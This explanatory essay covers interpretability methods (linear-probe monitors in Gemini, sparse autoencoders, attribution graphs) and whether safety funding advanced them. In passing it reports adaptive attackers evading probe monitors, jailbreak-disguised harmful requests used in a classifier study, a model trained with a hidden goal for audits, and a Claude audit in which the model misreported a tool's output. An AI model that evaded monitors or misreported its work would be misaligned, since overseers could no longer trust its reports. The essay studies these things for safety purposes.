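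Google DeepMind has deployed probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. The simplest probes average their scores over the whole text, which dilutes a short harmful passage. If the ten words of a harmful passage score 5 each and the other 990 words score 0, the average is only 0.05. Taking the single highest score avoids this, but then one odd word can raise a false alarm. One of the team's best designs averages over windows of ten words or word fragments and takes the highest average, so the harmful passage scores 5 however long the text is.

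The team could have trained on long prompts instead, but that costs over ten times as much. Varied training data also helped, as did passing uncertain cases to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

Correlation without causation is less of a problem for a monitor than for a scientist, just as a smoke detector is useful even though it detects smoke and not fire. But a monitor becomes unreliable when the correlation breaks, which may happen by accident in new settings or because an attacker is trying to break it. Kramár and colleagues made good progress on the first problem, but conversations with many turns remain difficult, and attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded about as often as before. Anthropic got a better result, but it tested a whole system, in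 another domain and against human attackers, so the result is weak evidence of how well a probe would hold up alone. In an earlier study of monitors that use little compute, Anthropic warned against taking test scores at face value before attackers have had a chance to adapt.

### What safety researchers invented and what they adapted

Safety researchers did not invent linear probes, steering vectors, or most of the engineering around the monitors. Kramár and colleagues trace two-stage screening to a 2001 paper by Paul Viola and Michael Jones, and the practice of taking the highest score over short windows to text classifiers from 2011 and 2014.

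Turner and colleagues' clearest technical contribution was making a steering vector from two prompts without any search. Others would probably have had even this method within months if the group had never started. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method the same year, using probes to choose where to steer. Subtracting activations was also already familiar from image generators.

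Without dedicated safety work, the deployed monitors might have taken somewhat longer to develop. Cunningham and colleagues say that the first version's cost and refusals limited its use, and any company with paying customers would want to reduce both. Companies also have commercial reasons to stop criminals from using their products. The commercial case is weaker for rare catastrophic misuse, where Anthropic spent much of its effort, but a probe built to catch fraud could be retrained at little cost to catch weapons-related misuse.

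It is harder to imagine anyone without an interest in safety running the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. The method was two years old and cheap, but the experiment's purpose was to check whether a product's excellent test results were misleading. It also required access to an unreleased model's activations, which outside testers usually lack, so even if a charity had paid for the idea, Anthropic would have had to agree to its use.

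## Sparse autoencoders

A linear probe finds only the property it was trained to find, because its training requires texts with and without that property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without such examples. From millions of a model's activations, it learns a large dictionary of directions, and it rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of those directions. If superposition is real and the method works, the dictionary is a list of the model's features, including ones nobody expected.

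From 2023 to early 2025, much of the interpretability field worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the people who started this work were mostly worried about AI risk. But the idea came from neuroscience, and a group from Facebook and two universities had already applied it to a language model. SAEs are therefore a good case for studying what safety researchers add to an idea that anyone could have picked up.

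### Rebuilding an activation

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of feature strengths *c*, called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation *x̂* of the activation. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, computed them like this:

*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*

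Each row of the matrix *M* is the direction of one feature, *b* is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to minimise

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features in the code, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the weight of this penalty.

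Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) is twice the third feature, so the code (0, 0, 2) reconstructs it with zero error. The code (1.2, 1.6, 0), which uses the first two features, also has zero error. But the penalties are 2α for the first code and 2.8α for the second, so training favors the first. The features must all have length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the features longer and the codes smaller.

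The encoder has to produce the code in one step, and it can't always produce the right one. Multiplying the activation by the three directions gives scores of 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Offsets of −1.6 on the first two features bring both to zero and leave the right code. But the same offsets would also set the first feature to zero when it is present at a strength of 1. Such mistakes are easier to avoid if the encoder's weights are separate from the decoder's. A program can also search for the best code for each activation, but this is much slower.

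The penalty also makes feature activations too low. If an SAE with one feature has to reconstruct the number 2, and α is 1, then the loss for a code of *c* is (2 − *c*)² + *c*, which is lowest at *c* = 1.5 instead of 2. Some later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had published this technique in 2013, in work unconnected to AI safety.

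### From the visual cortex to BERT

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, at Cornell University, were trying to explain why cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to edges at particular places and angles. They had a program learn a dictionary of patterns that could be combined to reconstruct small patches of nature photographs, with a penalty for using many patterns at once. The learned patterns resembled the edges that the cells respond to. This method, sparse coding, became a standard tool in neuroscience and signal processing.

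Language researchers later used sparse coding on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. A word with several meanings has only one vector, which sparse coding can split into parts for different meanings. One such analysis breaks "apple" into 0.16 of "fruit", 0.22 of "mobile and IT", 0.09 of "dessert", 0.11 of "organism" and 0.42 of other things. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues published work of this kind in 2018, and Anant Subramanian and colleagues did it with a sparse autoencoder the same year. Sparse autoencoders had therefore been applied to language at least four years before safety researchers adopted the method.

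*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended dictionary learning from word vectors to transformers. The four authors included Olshausen and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. They objected that linear probes can only confirm structure that linguists already know about. They learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT, Google's language model, and looked at the words that activated each entry most strongly.

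One entry responds to "left" in the sense of departing. At the bottom of the network, it responds no more strongly to the verb than to other uses of the word. By layer 4, the strength of its response alone distinguishes the verb from other uses about as well as a version of BERT trained for the task, with F1 scores (which combine false alarms and misses) of 96.5 and 96.3 respectively. Another entry responds to measurements converted in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)", which isn't a standard grammatical category. None of the 200 words that activated it most strongly in layer 6 fitted this pattern, but 95.5% did in layer 10.

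They also tested an entry for lists of adjectives by editing one of its sentences. Replacing the cheerful adjectives with gloomy ones lowered the entry's strength only from 9.5 to 8.2, and an unrelated sentence gave 0, so the entry was responding to grammar rather than mood. The paper's stated aim was to visualise how transformers work, and it doesn't mention AI risk.

### Three groups in ten months

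In September 2022 Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which showed superposition arising in small networks and named dictionary learning as one way to recover the features.

Conjecture, a London AI safety startup founded that year with private investors' money, tried this next. To test whether an SAE would recover a network's real features or just another set that also rebuilt the activations well, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge made artificial activations from features they had chosen, with twice as many features as dimensions. In December 2022, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* reported that the SAE had recovered almost all of these features. It worked over a fairly wide range of penalties, and even with a dictionary eight times too large.

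On a small real language model, the results looked so different that the three researchers couldn't tell whether the method had worked. They also worried that a dictionary might take more compute to train than the model it described, and they asked whether they should continue, given their safety goals. They published quickly so that others could build on the result.

Two groups trained sparse autoencoders on language models. Hoagy Cunningham, who later worked on Anthropic's probes, led one of them under Sharkey's supervision. The acknowledgements in that group's paper are a good guide to who funded independent safety research in 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charity fund concerned with catastrophic risks, supported one author and Open Philanthropy another, while Cunningham had help from MATS. But the group also used free computing from the cloud company CoreWeave and free access to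 OpenAI's models, which it used to write and test descriptions of the features. Its stated motive was that AI systems might one day deceive people, and that a complete list of a model's features could rule this out.

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small open models. The SAE features were easier to describe than neurons or the directions found by principal component analysis, although this advantage had nearly disappeared by the last layer. The descriptions were still often poor. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 means that the description predicts the feature's strength perfectly. The SAEs also lost much information. Replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of words it is choosing between) from 25 to 40.

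*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why Anthropic gave up its first approach, which was to build models without superposition. It uses the example of a network with a single on-off neuron and four features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict the right word when A appears but must split its probability among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the network always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

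"Towards Monosemanticity" trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. To check that the features weren't an accident of one training run, it repeated the process on a second transformer with different random starting weights. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

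The two groups published their results within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. According to *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), a post by one of Cunningham's co-authors, both had followed Conjecture's lead and were pleasantly surprised by the overlap. The co-author wasn't sure how directly Conjecture had influenced Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues say Anthropic was already exploring several approaches in parallel, and that Sharkey's group deserves credit for concentrating on this one.

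### Why the 2021 paper didn't start the wave

Speed is part of the answer. Yun and colleagues used a slow encoder that searches for the best code for each word vector. They trained it for 200,000 steps of 200 vectors each, or 40 million in all, which took about two days on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, Anthropic's 8 billion activations would have taken more than a year. But Cunningham's group got interesting results with only 5 to 50 million activations, about as many as Yun's group used. Two days of computing would not stop a student from trying something similar.

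Obscurity isn't a good explanation either. Yun and colleagues' paper appeared only at a workshop, but it had a famous co-author and came with code. Some people outside the big laboratories noticed it. The blogger credwood, in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, called it the most promising work in the area at a time when Anthropic had published results only on toy models.

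More likely, few people had a reason to build on the work of Yun and colleagues, who offered dictionary learning as a supplement to probes for studying BERT. After *Toy Models of Superposition*, the same dictionary seemed to list the network's basic components, and a community of researchers wanted to identify such components so they could check networks for deception. Capabilities researchers had no comparable use for it, since a product team gains little from knowing which part of BERT recognises converted measurements.

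Some of the difference was lucky timing. By 2023, capabilities research had produced language models that were far more interesting to study, as well as GPT-4, which could describe thousands of features that Yun's group would have had to read through by hand. But Conjecture's researchers started before either existed.

### Claude, GPT-4 and Gemma

An SAE for a large model is itself a large model. Bricken and colleagues gave the example of a layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times that size. The encoder and decoder each need 10,000 × 1,000,000 weights, or 20 billion in total for one layer. They concluded that much of the research agenda now depended on engineering and scaling. The companies building the largest models have plenty of experience with both.

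In May 2024 Anthropic described SAEs with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, and when researchers amplified it enough, the model claimed to be the bridge. A month later OpenAI described an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions reduced its performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the SAE missed much of the information GPT-4 relied on.

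Safety teams did this work in both companies. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's paper, had led a team set up to control future AI systems. OpenAI had dissolved that team in May, and both men had left before the paper came out. A safety team inside a company can use models and computers that no charity could buy, but the company can also dissolve the team within a month.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has released its SAEs for free. Its first collection, Gemma Scope, covered the open Gemma 2 models in 2024. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the whole Gemma 3 family, up to a model with 27 billion weights, and also includes related networks called transcoders. Google says producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training networks with more than a trillion weights in total. University groups can't train SAEs on this scale, but they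 can now use Google's.

### Comparisons with linear probes and prompts

By the time Gemma Scope 2 came out, the team behind it had lost much of its enthusiasm for SAEs. It had spent a large part of 2024 on them, mostly improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. Nobody knew how much a given improvement helped in practice, because there is no list of a language model's true features to compare with. So Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues looked for a task that would matter even to people with no interest in interpretability, and published the results in March 2025.

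The researchers trained classifiers to detect harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. To make the task hard, they disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous question contained. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training. They expected SAEs to do well because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn quirks of the training examples than one that uses every number in the activation.

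| What the classifier could use | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The whole activation (an ordinary linear probe) | Nearly perfect, including on the new kinds of request |
| One SAE feature | Could not even fit the training examples |
| About 20 SAE features | Good on familiar kinds of request, distinctly worse on new ones |
| The SAE's reconstruction of the activation | Significantly worse than the ordinary probe on new kinds of request |

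The last row is the most damaging to SAEs, because there the classifier could use the whole dictionary at once. It suggests that the SAE loses some information about harmful intent. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap between SAE features and ordinary probes. Smith and colleagues note that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE correctly found none and the probe had learned a useful mixture. The cause matters little to a company that wants to catch harmful requests.

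In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison on 113 classification tasks. They focused on conditions where they expected SAEs to have an advantage: little training data, very few examples of one class, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAEs won on some individual tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how promising results repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a good simpler method.

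Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the studies could share a blind spot. But both groups had put a lot of work into SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues say they really wanted SAEs to win. Researchers with that bias are more likely to have judged SAEs too kindly than too harshly.

SAEs also did poorly at steering at first. In early 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford compared ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. Prompting worked best, and SAEs were not competitive. Later that year, Dana Arad and colleagues found that many SAE features describe the model's input but have little effect on its output. Using only features that do affect the output made steering two to three times as effective, which brought SAEs close to methods that learn from labelled examples, so the earlier poor result was partly due to using the wrong features.

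Another group of researchers gave SAEs a test that some saliency maps had failed in 2018. They trained SAEs on untrained transformers with random weights, then had a language model describe and score the features. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers. This can happen because text has structure of its own. Even a random network turns the word "the" into a particular pattern of numbers each time, and an SAE can learn that pattern. The features of random networks tend to follow single words more than abstract ideas. But a high interpretability score, which had been the main evidence in favour of SAEs since 2023, does not by itself show that a feature is part of anything the model has learned.

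Smith and colleagues found a further problem with such scores: they usually count every feature equally. If a dictionary has nine clear features, each active on one word in 1,000, and one incomprehensible feature active on every second word, then 90% of its features are interpretable, but the incomprehensible one accounts for 98% of the activity.

The sparsity penalty itself causes some of these faults. In the example with three features, training selects the single feature (0.6, 0.8) because it incurs a smaller penalty, and would do so even if the model were using the other two. An SAE can therefore merge features that the model represents separately. A specific feature, such as one for the word "snake", can also take over part of a general one, such as "begins with S", so that the general feature fails to respond to "snake". Gemma Scope 2 uses a newer training method that reduces this problem,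 but an SAE still cannot show which description matches what the model does.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

All of those comparisons gave the rival method labelled examples of what it had to find, or at least a name for it. SAEs were originally attractive because they need neither, and their best results come from situations where nobody knows what to look for.

In Bricken and colleagues' small model, for example, a dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to strings that decode to readable text. Few people would have thought to build a probe for that. The example also suggests there may be no correct number of features, since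 larger dictionaries keep splitting broad features into narrower ones.

SAEs were also useful in the DeepMind experiment in which linear probes outperformed them. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that the harmful and harmless requests came from datasets with different formatting, such as brackets at the end, which a classifier could have used to tell the requests apart without detecting harm. They removed these differences before making their comparison, so the linear probes also benefited from the cleaner data. However, Kantamneni and colleagues were able to find similar faults with simpler methods, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that, with more time, they might have found the differences without SAEs.

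Audits of Claude have given similar results. In an experiment published in March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked other teams to find it. SAE features led to the goal, but one of the researchers later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers used an SAE to identify features that had grown more active during training, which a pair of contrasting prompts can't reveal. But the directions from such pairs also worked, and the DeepMind team interprets the experiment as showing that SAEs did not beat them.

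Anthropic still uses SAEs in its audits. Its February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes cases in which the model worked out one answer to a maths problem but kept writing down another, sometimes because training had rewarded the wrong one. The auditors hadn't set out to measure emotion-related features, but they found that SAE features associated with panic and anxiety were active while this happened. Researchers name features based on the texts that activate them, so the finding doesn't show that the model felt anything.

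Consistent with this record, the DeepMind team had concluded by late 2025 that SAEs are powerful for discovering things researchers don't yet know to look for, but that once researchers know what they want to study, it is better to collect examples of it and use a simpler method.

### Whether safety funding caused it, and whether it paid off

Safety funding very probably caused the later development of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but not the original idea or its first application to a transformer. All three groups that developed SAEs for language models in 2022 and 2023 gave reducing AI risk as a reason for their work, and safety teams did most of the scaling in the following year.

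No single group was essential. Sharkey later estimated that Conjecture's report had brought progress forward by 0.1 to 4 months. He had an incentive to overestimate the effect of his own work, so the true figure is unlikely to be much higher. A reader of *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* called the events of 2023 a case of multiple discovery, in which many teams were racing for easy results and none was critical.

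The groups that converged on SAEs weren't independent, so their convergence doesn't show that the method would have arrived without safety researchers. They had read the same two publications, shared the same worry and in some cases had the same funders. The best guide to what would have happened without the whole community is the year and a half after Yun's paper, when the method was public and hardly anyone developed it. Academics would probably have returned to it in time and built dictionaries for small open models. A dictionary for GPT-4 or Claude seems less likely, because building one takes a large budget, access to a private model and a manager who doesn't expect a better product in return.

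The evidence that the effort was worth it is weaker. The companies that monitor users' requests by looking inside their models mainly use linear probes, which cost safety funders almost nothing to invent. Arora and colleagues reported in 2026 that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAE features do, which, if correct, also casts doubt on part of the original argument for SAEs. Smith and colleagues think the field invested too much in them. The evidence in favor of the investment includes the discoveries and audits made with SAEs, and the attribution graphs that researchers later built from SAE-like features.

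Some of the waste was avoidable. Linear probes had been available since 2016 and small SAEs since 2023, so anyone could have compared the two about a year before the DeepMind team did. The team now says it would have progressed much faster if it had measured SAEs on practical tasks from the start. A funder could have made that comparison a condition of a grant. In 2023, though, a method that might list everything a model represents was worth trying even if it was unlikely to succeed, and researchers had to build SAEs for large models to learn the method's limits.

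SAEs probably arrived years earlier because of safety researchers, which is the *T₀* − *T₁* term in the formula *v* × (*T₀* − *T₁*). But *v* was lower than hoped, and nobody had tried to measure it until most of the money was spent.

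## Attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder lists the features present at one point in a model, but it doesn't show what they do. Several features can be active while a model answers a question, even if only one of them affects the answer. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features contributed to which others, and to the next word, on one prompt. Anthropic's interpretability team published the best-known way of making one in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model.

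### Making a graph

The main obstacle is the block of neurons in each layer, known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Suppose a neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 1.5 and replaces a negative result with zero. Features A and B each supply 1, so the neuron's output is 0.5. Removing either feature brings the output to zero, so each seems responsible for all of it, and there is no single right way to divide the output between them.

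Ameisen and colleagues get round this by replacing the MLPs with something easier to trace:

1. Train a transcoder, a network that predicts each MLP's output from its input, using a few features from a large dictionary.
2. Run a prompt through the model and put the transcoder's features in place of the MLPs. Add whatever the transcoder got wrong as separate error terms, and freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each word position draws on earlier ones.
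3. Compute the linear effect of each active feature on every later feature and on the output.
4. Prune the features and connections that have little influence on the output.
5. Group features with similar roles by hand.
6. Test the resulting explanation by changing the features in the real model.

A transcoder differs from an SAE in what it has to predict. An SAE rebuilds the activation it receives, while a transcoder imitates a step of the calculation. Anthropic's version is also cross-layer, meaning that each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If *x*(ℓ) is the running list of numbers that layer ℓ's MLP reads, then the features' activations *f*(ℓ) and the predicted MLP output *m̂*(ℓ) are

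*f*(ℓ) = JumpReLU(*E*(ℓ) *x*(ℓ))

*m̂*(ℓ) = *D*(1→ℓ) *f*(1) + *D*(2→ℓ) *f*(2) + … + *D*(ℓ→ℓ) *f*(ℓ)

where *E* and *D* are learned matrices and JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. As with an SAE, training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for using many features.

Because of the error terms, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt. This doesn't mean that it gets there in the same way. What the replacement offers is simple arithmetic. With the attention patterns and rescaling factors frozen, the edge from a source feature *s* to a later target feature *t* is

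*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*(*s*) is the source's activation. The effective weight *w* measures how well the direction that the source writes matches the direction that the target reads, added up over every route between them through the frozen attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" feature writes (1, 0.5) and a "say Austin" feature reads (0.2, 0.4). The weight is 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If "Texas" has an activation of 3, the edge is 1.2. If the other edges into "say Austin" total 0.5, its value before the threshold is 1.7. The contributions always add up, which they didn't for the neuron with inputs A and B.

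The weight is also a gradient, so an edge is the same quantity as "gradient × input" in saliency maps, calculated for features instead of pixels. This quantity is normally a rough approximation for a deep network, but here it is exact, though only for the frozen replacement model.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the edges' signs and convert them into shares of each target's total input. If "Dallas" supplies half the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to "say Austin", that path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With all the shares in a matrix *N*, the total strength of the paths between every pair of nodes is

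*B* = *N* + *N*² + *N*³ + … = (*I* − *N*)⁻¹ − *I*

Researchers prune an attribution graph by keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, which can still mean hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Grouping features makes the diagram readable. In one prompt about a made-up organisation, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the organisation's acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one. They tried automatic clustering, but it could not produce all the groupings they needed. The diagrams in the two papers therefore depend on the researchers' judgement of which differences to ignore.

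### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could identify the state and then the state's capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found both kinds of route in the graph. "Dallas" features contribute to "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "say Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skip the intermediate step.

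The researchers then intervened on the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, they used a second prompt about Oakland to find the model's "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" on the original prompt and activated "California" instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

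That result is hard to explain unless the model uses an intermediate representation of the state. The researchers chose and labelled the groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. Some of their other checks are weaker. Their procedure fixes the activations before a chosen layer, which guarantees that certain effects agree with the graph. In the methods paper, they also tried several layers and usually reported the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, because the procedure doesn't guarantee that those agree with the graph.

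The researchers could test their labels more strictly on arithmetic. In the graph for "36+59=", one set of features worked out the last digit and another estimated the size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column but kept the correct tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, the researchers could also plot each feature's response to all of them. The plots revealed that they had mislabelled several features when working from ordinary text. For instance, a feature they had labelled as representing any sum ending in 5 actually represented "6 + 9". Such errors would be much harder to catch in safety work, because nobody can plot every possible input for a feature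 labelled "harmful request".

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that this share is hard to quantify and that they published only successful cases. Even in those cases, the graphs explain only a small part of what the model did.

The transcoder's errors are easier to measure. Anthropic's largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, while its largest for Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. When the transcoder replaces every MLP without error terms to correct it, these errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original in only half of cases. The test excluded words that the original had predicted with at least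 80% confidence, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher.

The transcoder's errors appear in a graph as nodes with no inputs and no meaning. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, and Haiku refused it. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal. Transcoders do worst on unusual inputs, which are also the inputs an auditor would most like explained.

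Because attribution graphs freeze attention, they also don't explain why attention heads attend where they do. Asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers B. The graph shows that the model marked B as correct, but not how it determined this, because that depended on where the attention heads attended. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like this.

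A graph can also misrepresent the parts of the computation it shows. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, each trained on a single layer, show Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce one another through several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapses the chain of Copenhagen features into the first layer, which makes the graph shorter and easier to read but leaves out steps that the model may take.

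The researchers measured how often such differences matter by removing features from the real model and comparing the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put the effects in the right order. They also made the same changes to the replacement model and the real model. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers. This is accurate enough to suggest what to test next, but not to certify a model. Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find problems using these methods would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

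### Releases, extensions and an audit

According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in its fellowship programme led the work on a free library for making attribution graphs, together with the research group Decode Research. The library, released in May 2025, works on popular open models, and the website Neuronpedia displays the graphs.

Making a graph of a small model doesn't require a large company's budget. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on an H100, a graphics processor designed for AI, would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2 and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion version. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost roughly $500 and $10,000.

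Other groups soon tried the method on new problems. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applies it to sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17", which a model should complete with a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues had partly worked out how GPT-2 does this. Tasks like this are useful because researchers can compare the graph with an explanation obtained by another method.

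To reduce the manual labour, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique for grouping and labelling the features. But grouping still takes expertise. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends attribution graphs to models that process both images and text, human experts derive the final circuit from each graph.

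*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to image generators. The median rank correlation between the graph's predictions and the effect of removing a single feature was 0.64 on FLUX.1[dev] and 0.57 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, somewhat lower than Anthropic's 0.72, though the tests differ. The incoming edges failed to account for a median of 20% of the target feature's strength on FLUX and 43% on Stable Diffusion. The 43% overstates the problem because many of Stable Diffusion's features are very weak, so a small error is a large percentage. One graph took an average of 46 minutes on FLUX and 23 minutes on Stable Diffusion, using one data-centre graphics card.

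The most serious challenge is Arora and colleagues' finding that ordinary neurons can give circuits as sparse as those from learned features. If this holds generally, researchers could make useful graphs without training a transcoder, which is the expensive part. Ameisen and colleagues had expected neurons to give some useful results, but in their comparisons both kinds of transcoder clearly beat neurons, which is hard to reconcile with Arora and colleagues' finding.

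Later in 2025, Anthropic published an extension of the method that traces why attention heads attend to particular tokens. It also used a successor to the original transcoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing that model in February 2026. In one test, the auditors gave the model a tool that returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the auditors wanted to know whether the model was misreporting on purpose.

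Anthropic reports that the graph showed two competing routes to the answer. One led from the tool's output and promoted 492. The other, which determined the answer, led from a calculation the model had already done while reading the question. This suggests that the model wrote 491 because it had calculated that number, not because it intended to deceive anyone. But features related to deception and error became active after it gave the number, and other methods also indicated that it then represented its own report as misleading, so the number's origin doesn't excuse the model for leaving a false statement uncorrected.

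This case is better evidence of usefulness than the Dallas example, because nobody knew the answer in advance and the more alarming explanation was plausible. Someone who already suspected an earlier calculation could have tested for it more simply by changing the activations at that point in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools can often test a hypothesis, but argue that coming up with one is usually harder than testing it. They say that when their method works, a trained user can often see the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and the overall picture in an hour or two.

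### The parts and their sources

The practice of changing an intermediate step to see whether it matters comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. A medical researcher might use it to estimate how much of a drug's effect on strokes is due to lower blood pressure. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues applied it to gender bias in GPT-2. They gave the model openings such as "The nurse said that", set a single neuron to the value it would have had if the sentence had been about a man, and measured how far the prediction shifted from "she" towards "he".

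Kevin Meng and colleagues used a related method, causal tracing, in 2022 to locate facts in GPT. They added noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle" as the tower's city, then restored one activation at a time from a clean run. If restoring an activation brought back "Seattle", that activation probably carried the fact. Both studies used forms of activation patching, whose disputed origins were discussed earlier, and both grew out of academic research on language models. Yonatan Belinkov, a language researcher who co-wrote both, also commented on Ameisen and colleagues' paper before publication.

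Patching is slow because each activation needs its own run of the model. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues, who included a researcher at the safety nonprofit FAR AI, automated the search by removing connections one by one and keeping those that mattered. Neel Nanda popularised a faster approximation, attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once:

effect ≈ (patched activation − original activation) × gradient

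If patching would raise an activation by 2, and the output rises by 0.3 for each unit of that activation, the estimated effect on the output is 0.6. Backpropagation computes the gradient, which is 0.3 in this example.

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues, a safety-minded group at OpenAI, introduced the idea of explaining a network as a circuit of features, which they applied to image models. Olah then co-founded Anthropic, where his team showed in 2021 that freezing the attention patterns makes the rest of an attention layer linear.

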